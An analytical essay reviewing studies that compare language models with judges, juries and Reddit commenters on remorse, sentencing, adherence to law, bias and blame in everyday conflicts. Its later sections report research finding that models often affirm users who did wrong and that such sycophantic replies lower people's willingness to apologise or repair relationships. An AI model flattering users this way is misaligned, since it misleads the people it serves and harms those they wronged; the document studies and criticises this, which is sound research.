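In February 2026, a judge in Christchurch, New Zealand, sentenced a woman who had burned down her rented house and later assaulted people who came to help or arrest her. Her lawyer presented letters of apology. Judge Tom Gilbert suspected that AI had written them, so he asked two AI tools to draft a letter to a judge expressing remorse and found the results very similar. The woman admitted that she had used AI to "help" with the letters, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*.

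The defendant's lawyer argued that some defendants can't find the right words and need help. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* quotes Judge Gilbert as saying that "simply producing a computer-generated letter does not really take me anywhere" in deciding whether remorse is genuine, though he did not criticise her for using the tool. The prosecutor accepted that using AI did not mean the defendant lacked remorse.

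Gilbert started from a sentence of 45 months and took off 15% for the defendant's guilty pleas, 20% for her background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. Her lawyer had asked for 10% for remorse, which would have shortened her prison sentence by a little over two more months. The letters might not explain all of that difference.

Courts had to deal with formulaic apologies long before AI. *Professional regulation and attitudinal issues*, an article on British tribunals that discipline doctors, describes how doctors can prepare a "redemption script" because they know what a tribunal expects to hear. A doctor who departs too far from the script may seem to lack insight into what he did wrong, but one who follows it too closely may seem insincere. One doctor seemed to be ticking boxes, which cast doubt on his remorse.

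AI lets anyone produce a well-written apology with almost no effort. Writing a letter used to take some time and thought, so it was at least weak evidence of remorse. Models also apologise when there is nothing to apologise for. In games that Ufeoshi and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated.

AI can make a convincing apology letter much weaker evidence of remorse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of remorseful defendants and 20% of unremorseful ones can write a convincing letter by themselves. Such a letter then triples the odds that its writer is remorseful, because 60/20 is 3. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 90%, the same letter multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06. The judge then learns almost nothing about remorse from the letter, even if the defendant is sincere.

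The loss is unfair to sincere defendants who write badly, because they benefit most from help and now risk seeming dishonest when they accept it. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026) recommends that lawyers have their clients write such letters by hand, or explain in their own words why the letter reflects what they feel. Handwriting is a weak safeguard because anyone can copy out a letter a model drafted. An explanation in person is better evidence, but a judge who sees only text would not hear it.

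A judge can also make the opposite mistake and trust words that the supposed speaker never said. At a manslaughter sentencing in Arizona, the victim's family showed an AI video in which the dead man appeared to forgive the defendant. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes it as probably the first of its kind in an American court. The judge praised the video as genuine and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that an appeal court set the sentence aside in September 2026 because the victim's sister had imagined the words attributed to him. The family had disclosed that the video was artificial, but the court held that disclosure did not solve the problem.

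GPT-5.4 wrote every statement in JuryBench, so those results are also about AI-written remorse. None of the statements came from a real defendant, and the lawyer rated only how remorseful each one sounded. A model that reduces a penalty because a letter sounds remorseful will reward anyone who asks another model for a good letter, but a model that ignores letters altogether will treat sincere and insincere defendants alike.

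In Christchurch, Gilbert had more than the letters to consider. The woman had offered to pay for the damage but had saved nothing towards it since pleading guilty in March 2025. Her lawyer said she had stopped using drugs and was living with her parents. Someone would have to tell a model these facts, and ideally check them, before it could weigh them.

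## Models and professional judges on the same cases

Jurors decide what happened, while judges also apply the law, which often requires them to ignore facts that would sway other people, such as a defendant's apparent remorse. Judges usually choose the sentence too, and remorse may count in that decision. Researchers have compared models with professional judges on both applying the law and sentencing, but have rarely varied remorse by itself.

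### A commander who regretted the war

The most detailed comparison is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and published in 2016. The experiment uses an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, headed the Yugoslav army's general staff and supported the Bosnian Serb army, which committed crimes against Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

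Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier decision holding that specific direction is not required, which favours upholding the conviction. The others read a decision holding that it is required, which favours overturning the conviction. The researchers replaced Perišić with one of two invented commanders. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had expressed deep regret for the violence of the war and become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had publicly ridiculed the tribunal and shown no remorse.

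A commander's attitude after the war has no obvious bearing on where he directed his help during it, so a judge who strictly follows the law should ignore that attitude. Legal scholars call this approach formalism. Legal realists argue that judges often depart from the rules for moral or practical reasons, and Spamann and Klöhn wanted to know which description fits real judges better.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the full text of the agreed facts, both sides' arguments and the tribunal's statute. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for the model, so they gave it summaries of that judgment and of the earlier decision. GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times. The resulting 100 decisions are repeated answers from one model, so they aren't equivalent to decisions by 100 judges. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 law students.

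The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages follow from the rates, differences and effect sizes that Posner and Saran report.

| Earlier decision favours | Commander | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Regretful | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unrepentant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Overturning | Regretful | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unrepentant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

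When the earlier decision favoured conviction and the commander was regretful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges. In the other three versions, including those in which the commander had mocked the court, it upheld the conviction slightly less often than the judges, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Across both versions of the earlier decision, judges upheld the unrepentant commander's conviction 93% of the time and the regretful commander's 56% of the time. GPT-4o upheld them 84% and 90% of the time, a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. It responded to the law instead, upholding 98% of convictions when the earlier decision favoured doing so and 76% when it didn't. The law students followed the earlier decision even more closely, and GPT-4o did not differ significantly from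 them in any version of the case.

The judges upheld the regretful commander's conviction 83% of the time when the earlier decision favoured overturning it, but only 40% of the time when it favoured upholding it. This makes no sense for either a formalist or a realist, and Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample is to blame. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so the 83% probably represents five judges out of six and the 40% four out of ten. Almost all of the apparent effect of regret comes from that group of ten, because the two commanders fared about equally when the earlier decision favoured overturning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much regret moves judges, though it is decent evidence that GPT-4o ignored regret.

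None of the written reasons mentioned sympathy, including the judges'. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its decisions, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students. The judges also wrote the shortest explanations. Three of them chose to overturn the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, and Spamann and Klöhn treated these choices as slips and corrected them. Posner and Saran found no such mistake in GPT-4o's answers. However, the judges had only an hour for the case.

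### Telling the model to consider regret

Posner and Saran tried several ways of getting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should too. In one variant, they told it to consider whether the defendant had expressed regret. Neither instruction made it more lenient towards the regretful commander. GPT-4o often mentioned his later conduct and then dismissed it, writing in one case that his efforts at reconciliation "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". The general instruction about sympathy did weaken the effect of precedent, which moved the model's decisions slightly closer to the judges'.

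Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, whichever version it read. They also asked about the five fictional judges in Lon Fuller's 1949 article *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, who have different philosophies and decide whether trapped cavers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would overturn the regretful commander's conviction. But when told to adopt the various philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, it gave practical and moral arguments for the rule it would have applied anyway.

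The commander's attitude made a significant difference to GPT-4o's responses under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran describe this as a step towards human judges, but they also report that the effect ran in the wrong direction, since the model agreed with the regretful commander's conviction more often than with the unrepentant commander's.

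Other models gave mixed results. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the regretful commander at both temperatures tested, and GPT-4.1 was at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one temperature and showed no effect at the other. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, showed no effect at either. Posner and Saran suggest that newer models could pick up subtle cues about the commanders that the summaries had removed for GPT-4o. This explanation doesn't fit their description of the method, because those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' arguments, which GPT-4o read in full.

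In 12 of the 14 reruns, the model was closer to the students than to the judges, but some models were far from both. Across the four versions, GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions differed on average by 21 points from the judges' and 11 from the students'. Gemini 3 Pro's differed by about 59 points from the judges' and 33 from the students'. We would expect gaps that large if a model followed the earlier decision nearly every time. Such a model would overturn the unrepentant commander's conviction whenever the earlier decision favoured him, whereas 88% of the judges given that decision upheld the conviction. Strictness about the law, which made GPT-4o look severe, could therefore make Gemini 3 Pro look lenient.

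### A better judge or a worse one

One reading of these results is that the model did the job better than the judges. The appeal raised a legal question, the commander's regret had no bearing on it, and a defendant's fate shouldn't depend on whether a judge likes him. Posner and Saran illustrate the idea with a study of bail in New York, where judges may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. A statistical model predicted this risk so much better than judges did that following it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without an increase in crime. The statistical model did better partly because many judges also weighed the seriousness of the offence, contrary to the law.

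Posner and Saran reject this reading because GPT-4o decided the cases as the students did, and few people believe that students are better than judges at judging. Their argument is weaker than it seems, because a student could apply a precedent more faithfully than a judge and still be worse at assessing witnesses, running a trial or deciding a case that no precedent covers.

Alternatively, experienced judges may have learned when a strict reading of the law leads to a bad result, and GPT-4o may be missing something that they rightly weigh. The judges did not have to follow the earlier decision, so they broke no rule by departing from it. Posner and Saran also point out that regret might be legally relevant, because a judge could take it as a sign that the commander lacked the guilty state of mind the crime requires. Some of Wu's simulated jurors drew the opposite inference, treating remorse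 as an admission of guilt. In the commander's case, however, neither the judges nor GPT-4o gave intent as a reason for responding to his regret.

The experiment can't settle which reading is right, partly because the two commanders differed in more than regret. The regretful one was also a Croat who had worked for reconciliation, while the other was a Serb who insulted the court, so it's unclear how much of the judges' leniency was due to regret. The regretful commander also expressed less than full remorse, since he regretted the violence of the war but contested his own guilt. And because this was an appeal against a conviction, the judges could only uphold or overturn the conviction. A judge who thought the defendant guilty but deserving of a shorter sentence couldn't act on that opinion.

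Posner and Saran think that models are formalist because they learn from texts that describe judging in an idealised way, with judges simply following rules. Judges contribute to this picture by leaving out of their opinions any sympathy that influenced them. This explanation is plausible but untested. They add that it might not hold for models trained further on human feedback, although the chat models they tested had already been trained that way.

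### When following the law helps the person at fault

War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary case in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 US federal judges decided a dispute about a car accident. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment at $750,000. The driver owed all of it under Nebraska law, but no more than $250,000 under Kansas law.

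The judges had to choose between the two laws. In half of the versions they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the rest they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both people lived. They also made either the passenger or the driver more likeable through details such as working as a paramedic rather than dealing drugs.

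| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Likeability had no significant effect on the judges or on any of the models. This weakens the earlier finding that sympathy sways judges but not models, although having an attractive occupation is different from showing regret.

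The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many of them thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, whether or not they liked her. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's flexible standard and 8 under Wyoming's fixed rule, which fits the idea that judges use discretion where the law offers it. Some of the South Dakota decisions may not have been errors, because that standard arguably lets a judge consider more than where the two people lived. The real gap between judges and models in following the law may therefore be smaller than the one in the table.

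GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the law required it, so in those cases it was more lenient towards the driver than many judges were. In the war crimes case, following the law made GPT-4o harsher on the regretful commander. Formalism can therefore make a model's decisions harsher or more lenient, depending on the rule.

Models can also abandon the rules if told to. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay participants and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than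 people. An organisation that uses such a model to apply its rules might therefore get very different decisions depending on whether the prompt mentions fairness.

### Closer to the average judge

Judges have more discretion in sentencing than in deciding appeals, and they vary widely in how they use it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models with the task alone, with worked examples, or with instructions to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

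The second result measures distance from the average judge, so it doesn't show whether the models were harsher or milder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five judges sentence the same man to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 8 years differs from it by only 2, so it does better than the judges on this measure even though it is harsher than three of the five.

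The study treats the judges' average as a minimal standard, since nobody knows the correct sentence, and argues that models that come closer to it than the judges do "are closer to any plausible ground truth". That doesn't follow, because being near the average helps if the judges as a group are roughly right, but not if most of them are too severe or too lenient. If the right sentence in the example were 3 years, the judges would be off by 3.4 years on average and the model by 5.

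Lower disparity still has some value. All of the judges read the same two cases, so the differences between their sentences came from the judges, not the defendants. A defendant has good reason to resent a system in which his sentence depends on who happens to hear his case. But a model could also be consistent because it overlooks relevant differences. If it gave the same sentence to an offender who was sorry and one who wasn't, it would produce less disparity than judges who took remorse into account. Consistency also spreads mistakes, since a model that is too severe could affect everyone it sentences, rather than only the defendants in one judge's courtroom.

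*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a smaller study from Haifa, compared models' sentences with those that courts had imposed in real criminal cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. The correlation alone would not have shown the similar severity, because a model that doubled every court sentence would still correlate perfectly with the courts. Different models also gave similar sentences, as did the same model when asked again. The models are old, since Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) released the study's data in October 2024. The data file is only 4.4 kilobytes, enough for perhaps a thousand numbers, so the finding on severity rests on a fairly small set of sentences.

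### Harsher sentences in Chinese cases

A much larger study found the opposite. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models sentence the defendants in 1,100 criminal judgments from Chinese courts, and concluded that models are in general several times harsher than the courts. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason before answering.

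Their figures support the weaker conclusion that the models were clearly much too harsh in some cases, but they can't show how common this was. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, because it can't fall below zero, so an average error of 219% must come partly from sentences that were far too long. However, cases where the court's sentence was short can dominate such an average. If a court imposes 2 months in one case and 100 in another, and a model imposes 20 and 60, the errors are 900% and 40%. The average error is then 470%, even though the model imposed 80 months in total and the court 102.

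The models may also have been harsher because they were instructed to assume that factors such as surrender or remorse were absent unless the case description mentioned them. The real judges had seen the whole case, so some of the gap may reflect reasons for leniency that the descriptions left out. This could help explain why the results differ from those of the Haifa pilot, though the studies also used different models and cases from different countries.

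Hu and colleagues mainly tested whether models' sentences changed when they shouldn't. They altered one detail at a time that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. On average, such a change altered a model's sentence in more than 15% of the judgments. Part of this is probably random, since models can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero. But 14 of the 15 models tested at that temperature also showed systematic bias, with more details shifting their sentences in a consistent direction than chance would explain.

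These biases often resembled those that earlier research had found in courts. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, models were generally more lenient towards women, and when household registration did, they tended to be harsher on people registered in rural areas. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones were also the most biased, so a model can resemble judges partly by reproducing their prejudices. Neither newer nor larger models were significantly less biased.

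### Victims, doctors and famous companies

Models may also be swayed by who the victim is or by the status of the accused. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for several such effects. One is the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. In Liu's version, a student lends a classmate her iPad and gets it back either intact or broken. Another test describes an embezzler, either a doctor or a receptionist, who steals from patients. In a third, models decide how much a company should pay for discriminating against its employees, and the company's prestige varies.

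| | Extra moral credit for the victim (9-point scale) | Doctor's sentence compared with receptionist's | Damages from prestigious company compared with ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | +0.9 | 2 months longer | 2.0 times |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | +1.4 | 1 month shorter | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.5 | 13 months longer | 2.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | No sentence given | 2.0 times |
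| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.9 | 3 months shorter | 3.1 times |
| People in earlier studies | +0.5 | 8 months longer | 3.0 times |

The models gave victims at least as much extra credit as people do, and mostly more. Prestige generally affected the models less than it affects people. The exceptions were DeepSeek in the doctor's case and Gemini in the company's. Liu ran each version about ten times and took the human figures from earlier research on other cases, so small differences mean little. None of the human figures came from professional judges sentencing the same embezzler. A longer sentence for a doctor does not necessarily show bias, since a court might reasonably think a doctor who steals from patients has betrayed a greater trust.

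The figures for people are differences between two versions of a case, so they can't show whether models give heavier sentences than people overall. The models' average sentences for the receptionist ranged from 2.1 years with DeepSeek to 3.9 with Gemini. A single model's answers could also vary widely. Gemini's awards against the companies ran from $20 million to $325 million, which casts doubt on the idea that models are always more consistent than people. Damages have no natural upper limit, so a model may have less to guide it than it does with prison terms, which judges usually set within a certain range.

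### Remorse by itself

No published experiment appears to have had models and professional judges sentence the same offender while varying only his remorse or only his guilty plea. The closest is Wu's, which used simulated jurors and whole statements rather than remorse alone.

Researchers could run a better test using existing materials from the apology experiments that Rachlinski and colleagues ran with judges. Giving current models both versions of the threat and robbery cases would show whether they give more or less credit for an apology than those judges did. The robbery would be the harder test, because a model that follows rules as closely as GPT-5 did might impose exactly the sentence the guidelines recommended, whether or not the robber apologised.

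## Verdicts on everyday conflicts

Most wrongs, such as breaking a promise to a friend or insulting a relative at dinner, never reach a court. Whoever hears about them decides whether the wrongdoer owes an apology. To see how models judge such conflicts, researchers often use "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a real dispute, usually with a partner, relative or friend, and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong.

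### How the forum assigns blame

Commenters answer with one of five labels. "You're the Asshole" means the narrator is at fault and the other party isn't, while "Not the Asshole" means the reverse. "Everyone Sucks Here" blames both, "No Assholes Here" blames neither, and "Info" means the story leaves out something important. Readers vote comments up or down, and the label in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official verdict.

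The forum gives researchers conflicts that nobody designed for an experiment and many human verdicts that are easy to count. Unlike in vignettes and mock trials, the narrator may be the wrongdoer. If the narrator pastes the story into a chatbot, the model has to judge its own user. Models tend to side with or flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so they might excuse a user for something they would condemn in a stranger.

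### Seven models on the same posts

For *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from late 2022 and early 2023. Each model chose one of the five labels and explained its choice in a paragraph. The agreement scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for less than that. A dash marks a figure that is missing or unreliable.

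| Judge | Narrator alone at fault | Both at fault | Other party alone at fault | Agreement with Redditors | Agreement with itself when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 17.0% | about 2% | 76.4% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 10.5% | 55.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | – | 75.0% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3% | – | 86.9% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3% | – | 88.1% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
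| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 5.1% | 1.0% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 35.5% | 7.6% | −0.52 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7% | 24.4% | 60.8% | −0.03 | 0.41 |

Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the narrator, alone or with the other party, in at most 13% of posts, compared with about 19% for Redditors. Llama 2 did so in 84% of posts. GPT-3.5, Gemma and Mistral did so in about 40%, but Gemma and Mistral mostly blamed both parties. Mistral also seems to have taken the forum's name literally and judged whether anyone deserved the rude word in it, which Redditors use as shorthand for being at fault.

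GPT-4 came closest to the Redditors, but its alpha of 0.34 is still low. High alpha scores are hard to reach when one answer is so common. A model that excused every narrator would match the official verdict on 76% of posts, yet its alpha would be slightly below zero. The models agreed with one another no more closely than GPT-4 agreed with the Redditors, and the most similar pair, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, scored 0.33. Still, when more models chose "Not the Asshole" or "You're the Asshole" for a post, a larger share of commenters had chosen the same label.

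The models gave all four verdicts on fault for one post. The narrator's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, wanted the morning-after pill but was afraid to ask the shop's staff to unlock the cabinet. She asked the narrator to buy it, and the narrator told her to do it herself. The top comment on Reddit blamed the narrator, arguing that the time to teach the sister to do things herself is when she's ordering coffee, not when her future is at stake. Claude Haiku praised the narrator as "a caring sibling", and GPT-4 blamed nobody. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the narrator, but for a lack of empathy. Most of the models treated the dispute as being about anxiety and gave no weight to what the sister was trying to buy, so they missed the harm that the narrator could most easily have foreseen. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post partly because the verdicts varied so much, so it isn't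 typical.

They also trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in the explanations. Models mentioned fairness more often than Redditors did, and feelings less often. Verdicts tended to favor the narrator when the explanation mentioned fairness, and to go against the narrator when it mentioned feelings or harm. Claude Haiku was almost 30% less likely to excuse the narrator when it mentioned feelings. As with Wu's simulated jurors, the stated reasons may not have affected the verdicts.

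### When the user did wrong

Those seven models are now very old, and some were harsher on narrators than Redditors were. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that 11 later models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, were more lenient. On average, the models affirmed the narrator's actions in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the narrator.

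In one of these cases, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

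The 51% figure may overstate the models' leniency. Every post in the sample had a verdict against the narrator, so a model could disagree with the forum only by being more lenient. A model that made mistakes in both directions would look sycophantic, because the test would count only the mistakes that excused the narrator. Other evidence suggests that the leniency is real. On general requests for advice, the models approved of the person's actions far more often than human advisers, who approved 39% of the time.

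Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being a narrator whom the forum had blamed, and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

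| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare participants who got a sycophantic reply with those who got a critical one. No group went without advice, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise, rather than sycophantic ones making them less willing. Participants reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they apologised. Still, the effect in the live chat is notable because a short conversation shifted views people already held about their own conflicts.

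Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the article with the same title, looked for an explanation in the replies. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or how that person might see things, which gave users little reason to think about whom they might have wronged.

Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply changed the effect, so it seems to depend on whether the model approves of the conduct. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) show in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that some measures of sycophancy do not separate approval from tone. They had a model rewrite Reddit comments that blamed the narrator so that each one acknowledged the narrator's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic on four common indicators, such as validation and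 positivity, which measure how a reply sounds. The 51% counts replies that explicitly affirm the narrator's actions, so this criticism largely does not apply to it.

People also liked the gentler criticism. In an experiment, 200 participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the narrator would be more likely to listen to them. The same was true of participants who thought the narrator was wrong. Simply telling a model to be more receptive can make it give in more often, but Isley and colleagues largely avoided this by first anchoring the model to its own independent judgment. They tested newer models than Cheng and colleagues did, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

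### Leniency or loyalty to the user

A model might excuse a narrator because it is lenient with everyone or because the narrator is its user. Retelling the story with someone else in the narrator's role should help separate these explanations, since the user is no longer accused.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from early 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged every version. On a smaller sample, they also changed how they asked for the verdict.

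| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same post, asked again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark suggesting who was to blame | 10.8% |
| First-person story without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Third-person story | 27.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No request for a verdict | 55.0% |

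The models' verdicts changed with the narration or format but not with trivial edits, much as earlier tests with other dilemmas had found. The last three rows come from 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of four different verdicts. That sample has a larger share of borderline cases than the forum does, and borderline verdicts change most easily, so these rows probably overstate how much the format matters compared with the narration. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem, as four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

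There is only weak evidence that models excuse narrators out of loyalty to the user. If they did, their verdicts should have become clearly harsher once the story was about somebody else. Across the first-person and third-person rewrites, 1,852 verdicts turned against the narrator and 1,254 turned in the narrator's favour, a net shift towards blame of only about 2.5% of all the verdicts on those versions. The first-person rewrite, in which the narrator was still the user, also changed nearly as many verdicts as the third-person one. Much of the instability must therefore have another cause, such as the loss of the forum's familiar phrases or the matching changes that the researchers made to the labels.

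The added remarks are further evidence that the models do not simply side with the narrator. Some remarks defended the narrator, for example by adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" or reporting that friends approved. These additions turned 1,404 verdicts against the narrator and 938 in the narrator's favour, the opposite of what one would expect from a sycophantic model. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he asked whether he was wrong, but three blamed him when he asserted his innocence instead.

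van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that self-defence damages a narrator's credibility. There is another possibility, because Gemini had instructions to remove any statement that contradicted the new one. In one case, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" and added a claim that the outburst was justified. The narrator lost an expression of regret as well as gaining an excuse, so some of the extra blame may show that the models had been giving credit for remorse.

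Admitting fault did not help narrators either. Adding "I feel like I messed up here", a confession that the behaviour keeps happening, or a report that friends disapproved to the narrator's account turned 1,931 verdicts against the narrator and 601 in the narrator's favour. Like some of Wu's simulated jurors, the models seem to have treated self-criticism as evidence of guilt. But a confession that the behaviour keeps happening is new information, so a sensible judge might well react to it.

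The models became much more lenient when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave them the story without asking for a label. The share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many answers offered sympathy and practical advice instead. These shares come from the balanced sample, so they don't show how often models would blame narrators across the whole forum.

Another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, and it classed more of them as containing no verdict than human readers did. That can't explain the whole drop. The model put about 21% of the free-form answers to the original posts in that category. Even if all of them had blamed the narrator, the total would be about 30%, still below 38%.

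This difference in format could explain why the results on leniency conflict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen required a label in their earlier comparison of seven models, and several models were harsher than Redditors. A person who asks a chatbot for advice usually doesn't ask for a label, and may get a far kinder answer from the same model.

This leniency may not be limited to users. Required and free-form verdicts differed about as often for the third-person stories as for the others, which suggests that models hold back blame when they aren't required to give a verdict, even if the wrongdoer isn't the user. But each version had only 100 posts, and the comparison didn't measure how lenient the verdicts were.

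The best evidence that models side with whoever is talking comes from an earlier test by Cheng's team, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite. When models received opposing accounts of the same conflict, they affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. However, a judge who thought nobody had done wrong might also reassure both people. A stronger test would describe one conflict from the perspectives of the wrongdoer, the injured party and an uninvolved friend, using the same facts each time, and ask the model for free-form advice on each account.

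### Changing the parties' genders

The other person in the story can also affect how much a model blames the narrator. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, using 11,270 posts about a conflict between two people. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female opponent. Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault. The title refers to people's well-documented tendency to evaluate women more favourably than men.

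Switching one person's gender changed from 5.2% of verdicts (Llama-3.1-70B) to 19.1% (Qwen-32B). Some of these changes were random, since the models did not always give the same verdict twice, but 64% to 73% of all the changes favoured the woman. After subtracting the changes that went the other way, the net shift towards the woman was between 1.7 and 5.2 percentage points.

A female narrator had 9% to 52% lower odds of blame than a male one, depending on the model. The opponent's gender mattered more. If the opponent was a woman, the narrator's odds of blame were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. In one post, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the rent and debt. All four models excused a male narrator with a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

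The multipliers sound larger than the net shift because they apply to the odds for a single post. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise a narrator's 2% chance of blame to about 16%. Most posts are much clearer than that, so their verdicts stay the same.

Sharma and colleagues argue that this is more than leniency towards women whose conduct is being judged. The models also judged a narrator more harshly for the same conduct if it affected a woman, and this effect was larger than the leniency. When asked about the opponent directly, the models rated women as more harmed, more sympathetic and more reasonable than men in the same position, and as less responsible for the conflict. These differences were about half a point or less on a ten-point scale, and they don't establish why the verdicts changed.

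Models don't seem to be simply siding with women, because a woman would then benefit about equally as narrator and as opponent, and she benefits far more as opponent. Some results do fit that explanation. On the forum, "Not the Asshole" means that the other party is at fault, so a model that blames the narrator may just be excusing a female opponent. The lower ratings for responsibility are also consistent with siding with women.

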